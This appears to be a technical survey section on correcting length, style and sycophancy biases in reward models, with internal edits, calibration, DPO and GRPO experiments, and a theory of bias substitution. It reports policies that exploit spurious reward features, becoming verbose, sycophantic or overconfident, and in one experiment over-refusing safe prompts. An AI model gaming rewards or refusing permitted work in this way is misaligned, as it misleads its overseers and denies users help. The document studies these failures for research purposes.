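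On the AlpacaEval candidates, calibration cut the mean absolute pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but raised the within-prompt figure from 0.10 to 0.12. All four newer reward models ended up favoring shorter answers to the same prompt. On GSM8K, all five models ended up favoring longer answers. Harder questions probably have longer answers with lower scores, so reward falls with length in the pooled data, and subtracting that trend favors longer answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

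The length-controlled win rate averaged over the five models was 49.7 percent for calibration and 51.1 percent for nulling. Within-prompt correlation predicts individual models' results poorly. After calibration, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest remaining correlation of any model (−0.228) but still won 51.2 percent of comparisons against its uncorrected version.

The comparison somewhat favors nulling, because Fein and colleagues built their direction from long and short responses to the same prompt. The calibration could use the same information by subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting the curve. In the example, the slope would then be zero and the scores would not change.

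### Choosing from up to 256 responses

Liu and colleagues used BiasReducer to edit the head of RM-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, then had the original and edited versions choose from the same sets of 16, 64 or 256 responses. The policies Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the responses. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the chosen responses for quality from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore length, formatting and confident tone, and separately marked the unnecessarily verbose ones. The table compares the original head with the version that combines several edits.

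| Policy | N | Quality | Unnecessarily verbose (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 → 4.97 | 65 → 55 | 246 → 221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 → 4.85 | 64 → 55 | 253 → 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 → 4.97 | 65 → 59 | 265 → 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 4.16 → 4.39 | 70 → 57 | 263 → 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 4.54 → 4.58 | 72 → 57 | 263 → 218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 4.43 → 4.49 | 74 → 62 | 267 → 225 |

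For both policies and every N, the edited reward model chose responses that were 10 to 17 percent shorter and at least as good. But the edit didn't remove all of the pressure toward verbosity. Between N = 64 and N = 256, the verbose share rose by 4 to 5 points with the edited head, compared with 1 to 2 points with the original.

At N = 256, the version with only one edit had slightly higher quality scores than the combined version (5.10 vs. 4.97 for Qwen, 4.56 vs. 4.49 for Llama), although the combined version had done better on all three reward model benchmarks. The differences are small and reported without error estimates, so they don't show that a single edit is better, but they suggest that the extra benchmark accuracy had little effect on the chosen responses.

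Liu and colleagues write that the edit reduced sycophancy in both best-of-N selection and GRPO, but their best-of-N results cover only quality, verbosity and length.

This is also close to a best case because the reward model was RM-Mistral, which gained 35.8 points on Arena-StyleConflict, while the other four reward models gained between 7 and 19. The prompts for the policy experiments also came from Arena, though Liu and colleagues used separate prompts for choosing edits and for testing.

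### DPO on labels from edited reward models

Shinoda and colleagues applied CIRM, which fixes selected neurons at their median values, to the reward models GRM (2 billion parameters) and FsfairX (7 billion). Each reward model labeled responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, and each policy then trained for one pass on its own labeled responses. Shinoda and colleagues also trained policies on labels corrected with their length penalty. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge.

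Each cell gives the result with no correction, with CIRM and with the length penalty, in that order.

| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Plain win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRM | 37.5 / 41.9 / 44.5 | 47.5 / 50.1 / 40.2 | 2,193 / 2,201 / 1,571 |
| Llama, FsfairX | 37.8 / 39.5 / 44.0 | 49.7 / 51.2 / 46.9 | 2,368 / 2,345 / 1,881 |
| Gemma, GRM | 58.8 / 59.2 / 61.5 | 57.2 / 56.6 / 50.0 | 1,779 / 1,739 / 1,400 |
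| Gemma, FsfairX | 55.3 / 57.8 / 61.0 | 58.6 / 60.5 / 54.6 | 1,931 / 1,923 / 1,611 |

CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate in all four settings, by 2.2 points on average, while response lengths barely changed. The length penalty raised it by 5.4 points on average but lowered the plain win rate by about as much. Which correction looks better therefore depends on how much of the judge's preference for long answers is justified.

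CIRM seems to have an advantage over a weaker penalty. If win rates changed linearly with the strength of the penalty, a policy trained with a penalty weak enough to match CIRM's length-controlled win rate would have a plain win rate 0.5 to 7 points below CIRM's. Nobody has trained policies with weaker penalties to check this, though it would be easy.

It is less clear why CIRM helped. With GRM, the natural explanation is that the edit made the preference labels less biased. The preferred response was the longer one in 54.9 percent of pairs before the edit and 51.7 percent after it, and the one with more exclamation marks in 67.6 percent before and 61.9 percent after. This does not seem to explain the results with FsfairX, where both policies trained on the labels improved even though four of the five biases in those labels became slightly worse, including length (63.2 to 63.4 percent) and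 bold type (67.1 to 68.3 percent).

Some of the improvement may be noise between training runs. For Llama with FsfairX, Shinoda and colleagues repeated the experiment but left the 100 neurons chosen for exclamation marks unedited. The length-controlled win rate fell from 39.5 to 37.1 percent, below the 37.8 percent with no editing. Either those 100 neurons matter more than the other 1,800 combined, or individual runs can differ by a couple of points, as much as most of CIRM's gains.

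The trained policies kept most of the surface habits. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, Gemma's responses averaged 1,323 characters before training, 1,538 after training with GRM, and 1,511 after training with the edited GRM. The edit prevented about an eighth of the increase in length and a sixth of the increase in bold type, but nearly all of the increase in paragraph breaks. With FsfairX, the edit made almost no difference to any of these. With GRM, the length penalty shortened Gemma's responses to 1,194 characters, shorter than before training, but exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per response.

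Shinoda and colleagues also tested whether less attention to format made the policies more truthful. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model gives false answers to misleading questions, scores rose in three of the four settings, by 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3 points, and fell by 0.3 in the fourth. These changes are too small to conclude much from.

Their more striking claim is that small edited reward models produced policies about as good as those from INF, a 70-billion-parameter reward model. This is true of the Llama policies and roughly true of the Gemma ones. But Llama trained with the unedited FsfairX already had a plain win rate of 49.7 percent, compared with 49.6 percent when trained with INF, so the edit accounts for only part of this result.

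### Calibrated scores in DPO

The calibration method did well in DPO despite its problem with within-prompt correlation. Huang and colleagues trained the same two policies with FsfairX and a larger version of GRM. Calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 points over the original scores in all four combinations of policy and reward model, and by 1 to 4 points over the length penalty. They don't report plain win rates.

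In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, calibration beat CIRM on the length-controlled win rate in three of four settings but lost to it on the plain win rate in all four. The reward model FsfairX prefers long answers, so a correction toward short ones is in the right direction, but calibration overcorrected. Afterward, FsfairX preferred the longer response in only 41.7 percent of pairs, almost the same as with the length penalty.

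Huang and colleagues also tested the policies on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Gemma averaged 63.7 percent before DPO, 58.9 percent after DPO with FsfairX, and 60.8 percent after DPO with the calibrated scores. The other three combinations also lost accuracy with the original scores and recovered some of it with calibration. Correcting a length bias can therefore protect abilities that have little to do with length. An internal edit might do the same, but CIRM's policy evaluation didn't include a comparable set of benchmarks.

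### GRPO with an edited reward head

GRPO is the hardest test of an internal edit in these papers. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Arena prompts, once with the original RM-Mistral and once with BiasReducer's combined edit. Everything else was the same, including the starting weights, KL penalty and schedule. After 80 training rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies on 100 held-out prompts.

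| Policy | Training reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessarily verbose (%) | Sycophantic (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 53 | 6 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74 | 8 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58 | 4 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 66 | 6 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70 | 11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55 | 3 | 291 |

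Training with the original reward made Qwen's answers 57 words longer and hardly better, while training with the edited reward made them only 11 words longer and raised their quality score by 0.29. Llama's answers improved equally in quality with either reward, but with the edited one they also became shorter and less verbose than before training. This is the best evidence so far that an internal edit can improve what a policy learns, because the policies could have learned to exploit any errors the edit left.

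The edit seems to have changed the direction of training as well as its strength. If it had only weakened training by shrinking the gaps between rewards, each policy should have ended up somewhere between its starting point and the result of full training. Weaker training could explain Qwen's length and verbosity, but Llama's answers ended up shorter and less verbose than either, and sycophancy fell below its starting rate in both policies. Reporting each policy's KL divergence from its starting point would help settle the question.

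The sample is small. If the judgments are independent, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between the two rewards is about 13 points for verbosity and 7 points for sycophancy. Both reductions in verbosity (16 and 15 points) slightly exceed the margin, as does Llama's 8-point reduction in sycophancy. Qwen's 4-point reduction in sycophancy, from eight responses to four, is within the margin.

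These margins account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Liu and colleagues used two random seeds for their reward model benchmarks, but they appear to have trained each policy only once with each reward. They also give no error estimates for the GRPO results. Results can differ considerably between reinforcement learning runs, so a second run could change the findings, particularly for sycophancy.

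The judge also marked responses for unsupported confidence, meaning claims stated more firmly than the evidence allows, but Liu and colleagues don't report the results. This is unfortunate because Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty in GRPO made a policy overconfident. A policy that shortens its responses by dropping caveats would look better on verbosity and length, and the quality score might not fully reflect the loss.

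### Longer training, larger models and repeated rounds

None of these experiments trains a policy for long. The DPO runs make one pass through fixed labels, and the GRPO runs last 80 rounds, with results reported only at the end. The runs may therefore have ended before a decline like the one Baldo and colleagues saw in story writing. Evaluating the edited and original rewards at regular intervals, well past the point where quality peaks, would show whether an edit prevents the decline or only delays it.

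The models are also small: the policies have 1 to 9 billion parameters and the edited reward models have at most 8 billion. A more capable policy may be better at finding the errors that remain in a reward, but a more capable reward model may have fewer errors or represent them in a way that is easier to edit. None of the papers reports editing a reward model used to train a production system, where both models would probably be much larger.

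Developers often train a policy, collect its new responses and train again, but the evidence also doesn't cover these repeated rounds. All three internal edits use a direction or a set of neurons estimated once, from responses that may no longer resemble the trained policy's. An engineer could estimate the edit again after each round, but this might remove a little more useful information each time. Testing this would require several rounds of training, measuring the same habits after each one.

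Language models judged nearly all of the open-ended responses. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may share the biases under study. Having people compare even a few hundred responses from policies trained with the original and edited rewards would be a valuable check.

No experiment here trains one policy with an edited reward model and another with a retrained version of the same model, which is the most important comparison for choosing between editing and retraining. Liu and colleagues had already fine-tuned RM-Mistral in two ways for their accuracy tests, so they could have made this comparison with two more GRPO runs per policy. Two retraining methods, RRM and the counterfactual method of Kim and colleagues, raised length-controlled win rates far more than CIRM did, but these results cannot replace the comparison because they involved different reward models, policies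 and opponents. The retraining methods also started from reward models that favored length much more strongly than GRM did, which left more to correct.

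## Theory and experiments on optimization pressure after an edit

An engineer tests an edited reward model on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses. The policy generates its own responses, and training can make some kinds of response far more common than they are in the audit. An edit that removes a bias from the audit scores can therefore still push the policy toward another bias. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution and present a theory of it, along with an experiment in which it seems to happen.

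### Correcting one feature of a reward

The theory builds on the reward's linear reliance on a set of measured features, such as a response's length and confidence. With the features in a vector Φ, the coefficients are

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φr],

where E is the average over the audit responses. This is ordinary least squares without a constant term. A single-axis mitigation is any change to the reward that brings one chosen coefficient closer to zero. The simplest version subtracts the feature's estimated contribution:

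r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ.

The edit makes gᵢ exactly zero and leaves every other coefficient unchanged, so the correction looks clean on the audit. But a policy can't always change one feature at a time. If its shorter responses also tend to be more confident, training that affects length will affect confidence too.

### An example with length and confidence

Suppose the length and confidence of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and the reward is w·φ. The exponential formula for the optimal policy gives a density proportional to

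exp(−½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + w·φ/β).

Completing the square shows that this is again a normal distribution with covariance Σ, but its mean is now

Σw/β.

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one feature and the reward. Optimization therefore increases any feature that correlates positively with the reward, even if that feature's own weight is zero.

Let length and confidence each have variance 1, with correlation −0.5, w = (1, 1) and β = 1. Training then raises both by 0.5. If an engineer removes the length weight, w becomes (0, 1), and training lowers length by 0.5 and raises confidence by 1. Confidence rises twice as much as before, although its weight is unchanged, because the reward for length had been lowering confidence through the negative correlation.

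The edit does not make the optimization any stronger in this example. The variance of the reward is 1 before and after the edit, so the KL divergence from the starting policy is also the same.

Real responses don't follow a normal distribution, but when β is large the formula is approximately right for any distribution, with covariances measured among responses to the same prompt. An engineer can therefore sample responses from the starting policy before training and check which habits correlate with a higher edited score.

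### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policies trained with the original and corrected rewards at the same β. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the other features are held fixed.

When quality is added to the example as a third feature, also with variance 1 and weight 1, every outcome occurs for some starting policy. The table shows the effect of removing the length weight for different starting policies, all of which have quality and confidence uncorrelated.

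| Outcome | Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Neutral substitution | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Harmful substitution | −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

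Length falls by 1 in every row, so all six would look like successes if we checked only the targeted feature. The reward model and the edit are also identical in all six, and Lamparth and colleagues base a theorem about the limits of benchmarks on this fact.

Although length is spurious in the overcorrection row, this policy's longer responses happen to be better, so rewarding length had also raised quality.

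An edit can also lower quality by being too strong. To tell the two cases apart, Lamparth and colleagues suggest training policies with the correction at several fractions of full strength. If some fraction gives better quality than the unedited reward, the full edit was too strong. In the overcorrection row, no fraction helps, because at half strength the edit still lowers quality by 0.15 points.

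The classification is flawed because it counts any change in another spurious feature as substitution, even a decrease. If longer responses are also more confident, removing a reward for length lowers both length and confidence, which is usually welcome. Lamparth and colleagues' simulated cases of substitution are of this kind. The term "substitution" better describes cases where the other feature increases.

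Existing results are hard to classify because few experiments measure features other than the edited one. When Fein and colleagues nulled the length direction in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the model chose worse responses from sets of 64. This could be harmful substitution if the chosen responses were also more confident or flattering, or overcorrection if they were not.

The choice of audit responses can also change the outcome. Lamparth and colleagues add a squared length term to the reward, so that the effect of extra length depends on how long the response already is. The estimated length coefficient is 1.0 on audit responses of average length and −1.4 on responses 1.5 standard deviations shorter. With the same reward model and starting policy, subtracting the first estimate lowers the policy's quality by 0.10, and subtracting the second raises it by 0.14.

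### How different edits behave in the example

The two-feature example also shows how the choice of edit matters. Suppose the hidden state consists only of length and confidence, again with a correlation of −0.5. The table gives shifts relative to the starting policy.

| Change to the reward | Weights (length, confidence) | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
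| Null a pure length direction | (0, 1) | −0.5 | +1 |
| Null the difference between ordinary long and short responses | (0.6, 1.2) | 0 | +0.9 |
| Apply LEACE | (0.5, 1) | 0 | +0.75 |
| Refit the score using confidence alone | (0, 0.5) | −0.25 | +0.5 |

One way to find a length direction is to compare pairs of responses that differ only in length. Nulling this direction removes the reward for length, but the policy's responses still get shorter because confident responses tend to be short. Ordinary long and short responses also differ in confidence, so the direction between them is (1, −0.5) in length and confidence. Nulling that direction instead keeps length from changing but raises the reward's weight on confidence. LEACE, the minimal linear erasure method, has a smaller side effect.

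All three edits raise confidence more than the original reward did, but refitting doesn't. Least squares sets the new weight so that the refitted score has the same covariance with confidence as the old score, and that covariance determines how much confidence shifts. The same would hold for quality or any other feature kept in the fit. The result is exact only if the fitting examples have the same covariances as the policy's responses. It is a good reason to try refitting the reward head without letting it use the length direction, a baseline missing from the papers on HARVE and BiasReducer.

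### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At each setting, they trained four policies with different random seeds for 600 steps each.

They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions without answer options, and on the multiple-choice test MMLU. On TriviaQA, the policies also had to state the probability that each answer was correct. The last row shows how well this stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

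| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The strongest penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy answered fewer TriviaQA questions correctly and became more confident. Policies trained without a penalty stayed near the starting level on these measures, so the penalty caused the decline, not reinforcement learning in general. MMLU accuracy didn't fall, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

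Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to hedging. Expressions of doubt take up tokens, and Skywork-Llama-8B nearly always scores a direct answer above a hedged one. At λ = 8, dropping a 10-token hedge reduces the penalty by 0.8 points and also tends to raise the reward model's score. Brevity and confidence are correlated here, as in the Gaussian example.

The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. At λ = 8, the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide (0.29 to 0.52), but it lies below the interval without a penalty (0.53 to 0.58). The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell, which accounts for 0.15 of the 0.19 increase. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the reward model's scores rose with stated confidence on these responses, or whether the policy refused more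 questions.

Sycophancy is another plausible substitute for length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people describing personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and prompt, so a penalty on length might favor sycophancy. In the GRPO runs, however, how often policies abandoned correct answers after a user objected showed no clear trend as λ increased (0.58, 0.65 and 0.60). Correlation between two features makes substitution possible, but whether it happens also depends on the task and the reward model.

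Other penalized policies have developed different faults. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues in which a length penalty in PPO didn't prevent a late decline in quality, and the policies became so cautious that they refused too much. Miao and colleagues didn't compare these refusals with an unpenalized policy's, so their experiment doesn't show that the penalty caused the refusals.

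### From a length penalty to internal edits and retraining

The GRPO experiment tested an output-level correction. Its result applies most directly to edits at the reward head, because nulling a length direction p works like a length penalty based on the network's own measure of length. If short responses are more confident, removing a reward for length can raise confidence however length is measured.

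The corrections may differ considerably in strength, however. Nulling at full strength removes only the reward's existing dependence on p, whereas λ can be as large as the experimenter likes. At λ = 4, responses ended at 188 tokens, close to the 192 before training, which is about what would happen if the correction exactly canceled the length bias. TriviaQA accuracy at that setting was 0.52, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.57, so it may not have fallen at all. The clear damage came at λ = 8, where responses became shorter than they had been before training.

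Full-strength edits are therefore not all equally risky. The experiment gives more reason for caution about edits above full strength, such as HARVE's. It may also understate the length bias of the unpenalized policies, because training capped responses at 256 tokens and so left little room for responses to grow longer.

If p is contaminated with confidence, nulling p could reduce the substitution or make it worse. The effects of edits in earlier layers are even harder to predict, so the only way to classify those edits is to train or select with the edited model and measure the result.

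Retraining on changed data can also lead to substitution. The policy follows the reward's covariances however the engineer produced them, so if length balancing brings the weight on length to zero and leaves the weight on confidence unchanged, the policy shifts exactly as it would after an edit. But retraining can adjust the other weights at the same time, as refitting does in the example, and the engineer can add pairs in which a hedged correct answer beats a confident wrong one. Whether this prevents substitution in practice is an open question, since there is no equivalent of the GRPO experiment with a retrained reward model.

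### Reward scale

An edit can also make a policy look less biased by weakening the whole reward. Fein and colleagues found that one Skywork model scored preferred responses on RewardBench 2 an average of 20.22 points above rejected ones. Nulling the hedging direction reduced this gap to 5.23 points. The same edit did not lower accuracy by more than 0.1 points in any of the three Skywork models, so an accuracy test would not reveal the change.

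In the Gaussian example, dividing all rewards by 3.9 would divide every shift by 3.9, including any gain in quality.

The size of this effect depends on the edit. Nulling length barely changed the same model's gap, from 20.22 to 19.84 points, and nulling hedging slightly widened the gap for AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 2.81 to 2.95. Fein and colleagues suggest that gaps narrow because the edits remove spurious differences, which may be partly right. The average gap on a benchmark is only a rough guide to optimization pressure, because policy training depends on reward differences among the policy's own responses to the same prompt.

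Removing a feature can increase the spread of the rewards. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, length correlates negatively with the other rewarded features, so it partly cancels them. Removing length raises the reward variance from 1.25 to 2. They recommend reporting the standard deviation of the rewards before and after an edit, or rescaling the edited rewards to the original spread.

Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. GRPO in its standard form largely avoids it too, because it divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation:

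Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r).

Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same values of A as scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which makes them as sensitive to the scale of the rewards as PPO without reward normalization. Many PPO implementations also rescale rewards within each batch, which removes much of the difference between PPO and standard GRPO.

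Normalization hides the loss of scale after an edit, but it can strengthen substitution. Suppose length and confidence are uncorrelated and contribute standard deviations of 3 and 1 to the reward, so the reward's standard deviation is about 3.2. A response that is one standard deviation more confident then gains about 0.3 after normalization. If an edit removes the length component, the same response gains 1, so normalized training rewards confidence about three times as strongly.

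### When further training restores a removed feature

Developers sometimes continue training a reward model, for instance on preferences collected from the latest policy. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use a small linear network to show how this can undo an edit. An encoder W processes the input x, a fixed projection P removes the direction that carries an unwanted feature, and a head w makes the prediction:

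ŷ = w·PWx.

Just after the projection, the network's errors correlate with the unwanted feature, because the feature would have helped to predict the answer. Gradient descent then changes the encoder's weights on that feature, W_u, at the rate

dW_u/dt = −(Pw) E[δx_u],

where x_u is the feature and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. The new encoding grows along Pw, the direction that the head already uses to read legitimate features. The projection blocks only the old direction, so it can't prevent this.

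Suppose the best linear predictor gives the feature a coefficient of 0.5, Pw has length 1, and gradient descent takes steps of size 0.1. If the feature has variance 1 and is independent of the others, and only the encoder changes, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 0.5. The network's coefficient rises from 0 to 0.05 after one step and to about 0.33 after ten.

This can happen if the engineer leaves the projection in place and resumes preference training of the earlier layers. If the engineer has instead saved the edit into w and then trains w as well, the head can relearn the old direction. Neither happens when the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains, as in the GRPO experiments with BiasReducer, because the updates change only the policy.

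The feature also regrows only if it predicts the preferred response in the training data. If correcting the data has removed that relationship, E[δx_u] is zero and nothing causes the feature to return. An engineer who plans to continue training therefore has good reason to correct the data as well as the network.

Fel and colleagues observed a similar effect in DINOv2, an image model. They trained it to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds on photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, while penalizing the classifier for relying on the direction that encoded the background. When they kept that direction fixed, training shifted the background encoding elsewhere in the model. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this shift and raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from about 85 to 95 percent.

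Linear erasure in an earlier layer had a different weakness, in that later layers could recover the erased feature. After Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at layer 9 during training, a new linear probe could barely detect the background there (AUC 0.59), but a nonlinear probe could detect it almost perfectly (above 0.98). Two layers later, linear probes could read it again. An edit at the reward head doesn't have this weakness because no layers come after it.

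### Stronger optimization

Freezing the scoring network prevents regrowth, but the policy can still exploit the score. Fel and colleagues trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to produce less harmful text, using a harmfulness direction in a frozen copy of the starting model as the reward. Average harmfulness on a set of jailbreak prompts fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the policies refused 14 to 20 percent of safe prompts, up from 2 percent before training, and with longer training they wrote long moralizing passages or repeated refusals. Because the reward used a single direction, the experiment is only indirect evidence about a full reward model with one direction removed. It does show that a reward based on an internal measurement can work well at first and still give bad results under longer optimization.

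The experiments on edited reward models used only brief optimization, so they don't show when such a decline would begin. The Gaussian example doesn't show this either, because quality in it changes in proportion to 1/β and so never rises and then falls. An edit that succeeds at one β could therefore fail at a lower one.

A better experiment would train policies with the original and edited rewards at several values of β and plot true quality against KL divergence from the starting policy. Comparing the curves at equal divergence would remove the effect of reward scale. If the edited reward's curve peaks higher, the edit has improved what the policy can learn. If the curves coincide and the policy trained on the edited reward merely stops at a lower divergence, a larger β would have had the same effect as the edit.

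## What benchmark scores can and cannot certify

Training policies at several strengths takes a lot of compute, so most papers on reward model bias rely heavily on benchmark accuracy. Benchmarks take little compute and reveal real faults, but an engineer can't tell from them whether an edit will improve a policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is true of any score computed on a fixed test set, however good the test set is.

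### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench 2 tests general judgment. Most of its questions come with four responses, only one of them right, and the reward model must score that one highest. Guessing would give about 25 percent, so DeBERTa's 26.4 percent is close to chance. An edit that badly damages the model will lower its score, but overall accuracy doesn't show which biases remain.

JudgeBiasBench tests each bias separately. The part Liu and colleagues used has subsets for length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness, and each pair includes a rewritten response. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model gives a higher reward to the response that the benchmark labels as better.

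RM-Bench varies style and correctness independently by giving each question correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short plain text, longer plain text, and longer text with Markdown. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives nine pairs per question, three for each split. The more elaborate answer is correct in Easy and incorrect in Hard, while both answers have the same style in Normal. In two of the three Hard pairs, the incorrect answer is longer, which helps explain why a simple length penalty does so well on this split.

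### Less reliance on style or a reversed preference

Suppose the correct answer's reward exceeds the incorrect answer's by q + s·Δ, where q comes from content, s is the reward model's preference for elaborate style, and Δ is how much more elaborate the correct answer's style is than the incorrect one's. On the Normal split, Δ is zero, so accuracy depends only on q. If s is positive, accuracy is highest on Easy and lowest on Hard. If s is zero, accuracy is the same on all three splits, and if s is negative, it is highest on Hard.

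Removing a preference for style therefore raises Hard accuracy and lowers Easy accuracy, but so does replacing it with a preference against style. Normal accuracy is the neutral point, so if Hard accuracy rises above it, the reward model must be favoring plain answers for their style.

Both outcomes occurred when Shinoda and colleagues applied the length calibration of Huang and colleagues to two reward models:

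| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, original | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, calibrated | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| FsfairX, original | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, calibrated | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

Calibration nearly eliminated GRM's style preference, with little loss of accuracy on the Normal split. It reversed FsfairX's preference, leaving Hard accuracy 6 points above Normal and 20 points above Easy. Judged by Hard accuracy alone, FsfairX would look like the greater success, because it gained 30 points and GRM gained 21. FsfairX's accuracy on the original RewardBench also rose, from 86.7 to 90.1 percent.

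The reversal also seems to have affected a policy. Gemma's responses grew from 1,507 to 1,931 characters after DPO on FsfairX's original labels, but only to 1,522 after DPO on the calibrated ones. Its length-controlled win rate was 5 points higher with the calibrated labels, but its plain win rate was 7 points lower.

A fall in Normal accuracy means the model has become worse at judging content, as Tulu did when Sun and colleagues removed another model's formatting features from it. A model can also score equally on Easy and Hard while still having style preferences, because opposite preferences on different prompts can cancel out, though both scores would then usually be well below Normal.

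Liu and colleagues report only Hard accuracy for BiasReducer, so any loss of accuracy on the other splits is unknown. Their results by subject give some reassurance that the edit did not reverse the models' preference for elaborate answers. After the combined edit, average Hard accuracy was 45 percent for chat, 44 percent for code and 48 percent for mathematics. If Normal accuracy is above 50 percent in these subjects, as one would expect, the edited models still prefer elaborate answers on average. In safety, where Hard accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, the edit may have reversed the preference.

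### Identical scores with different outcomes

Reporting all three splits would reveal a reversal on the test responses, but not every problem that can arise in training. Let r be the original reward, r′ the edited reward, R the true quality, Φ the list of measured features, such as length and confidence, and μ the distribution of test prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues consider every score B that depends only on the joint distribution of r, r′, R and Φ under μ. These scores include accuracy, win rates on fixed responses, correlations with length, and measures of the distance between two reward functions.

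The theorem says that for any strength β of the KL penalty there are four starting policies for which

B(r, r′, R, Φ; μ) is the same in all four cases, for every such B,

although r, r′, R, Φ, μ and β never change and the edit has a different outcome each time: success, contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection.

The proof uses the same kind of Gaussian example as before. The true quality R is one feature, the original reward is length + confidence + quality, and the edit removes length. In the test set, the three features are independent and each has variance 1. In the starting policy, length has covariance c with confidence and k with quality. Training on the edited reward instead of the original one then changes the average confidence and quality by

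−c/β and −k/β.

Any values of c and k are possible as long as c² + k² is less than 1, so all four outcomes can occur. The test set contains no information about c or k, because its responses don't come from the starting policy and can't show which of that policy's behaviors tend to occur together. The theory assumes bounded rewards, but normal distributions are unbounded, so Lamparth and colleagues truncate the starting policies far from zero and show that the outcomes stay the same.

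The theorem holds even if the scores use the true quality of every test response, which no real benchmark has. More accurate labels therefore don't solve the problem, and neither do more subsets or harder pairs.

Testing on the starting policy's own responses does help. If β is known, an engineer can sample responses y₁ to y_N to a prompt and estimate the average of any feature f after training as

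Σ f(yᵢ) exp(r′(yᵢ)/β) / Σ exp(r′(yᵢ)/β).

The same formula with r in place of r′ predicts the result of training on the original reward. Both predictions work only for mild optimization, because a few high-scoring responses dominate the sums as optimization gets stronger. If the scores follow a normal distribution, N responses are equivalent to about N·exp(−2·KL) equally weighted ones, where KL is the divergence that training would produce. At a divergence of 2, a thousand responses are equivalent to about 18. At 4, they are equivalent to less than one, so the engineer has to train the policy to learn the result.

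### Which measurements are enough

In a companion theorem, Lamparth and colleagues show that an engineer can classify an edit by measuring true quality and every other listed spurious feature on responses from two policies, one trained with each reward. The proof is short because the averages of these measurements define the outcomes. The theorem is useful because it shows what a paper needs to report.

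Measurements are noisy, so Lamparth and colleagues suggest ignoring changes smaller than a margin of error. The more features an engineer tracks, the more likely one of them is to exceed its margin by chance. With five independent features and 95 percent margins, the probability of at least one false alarm is 23 percent. Lamparth and colleagues accept this probability to miss fewer real cases of substitution. Using 99 percent margins would reduce the probability to 5 percent but miss more of the smaller changes.

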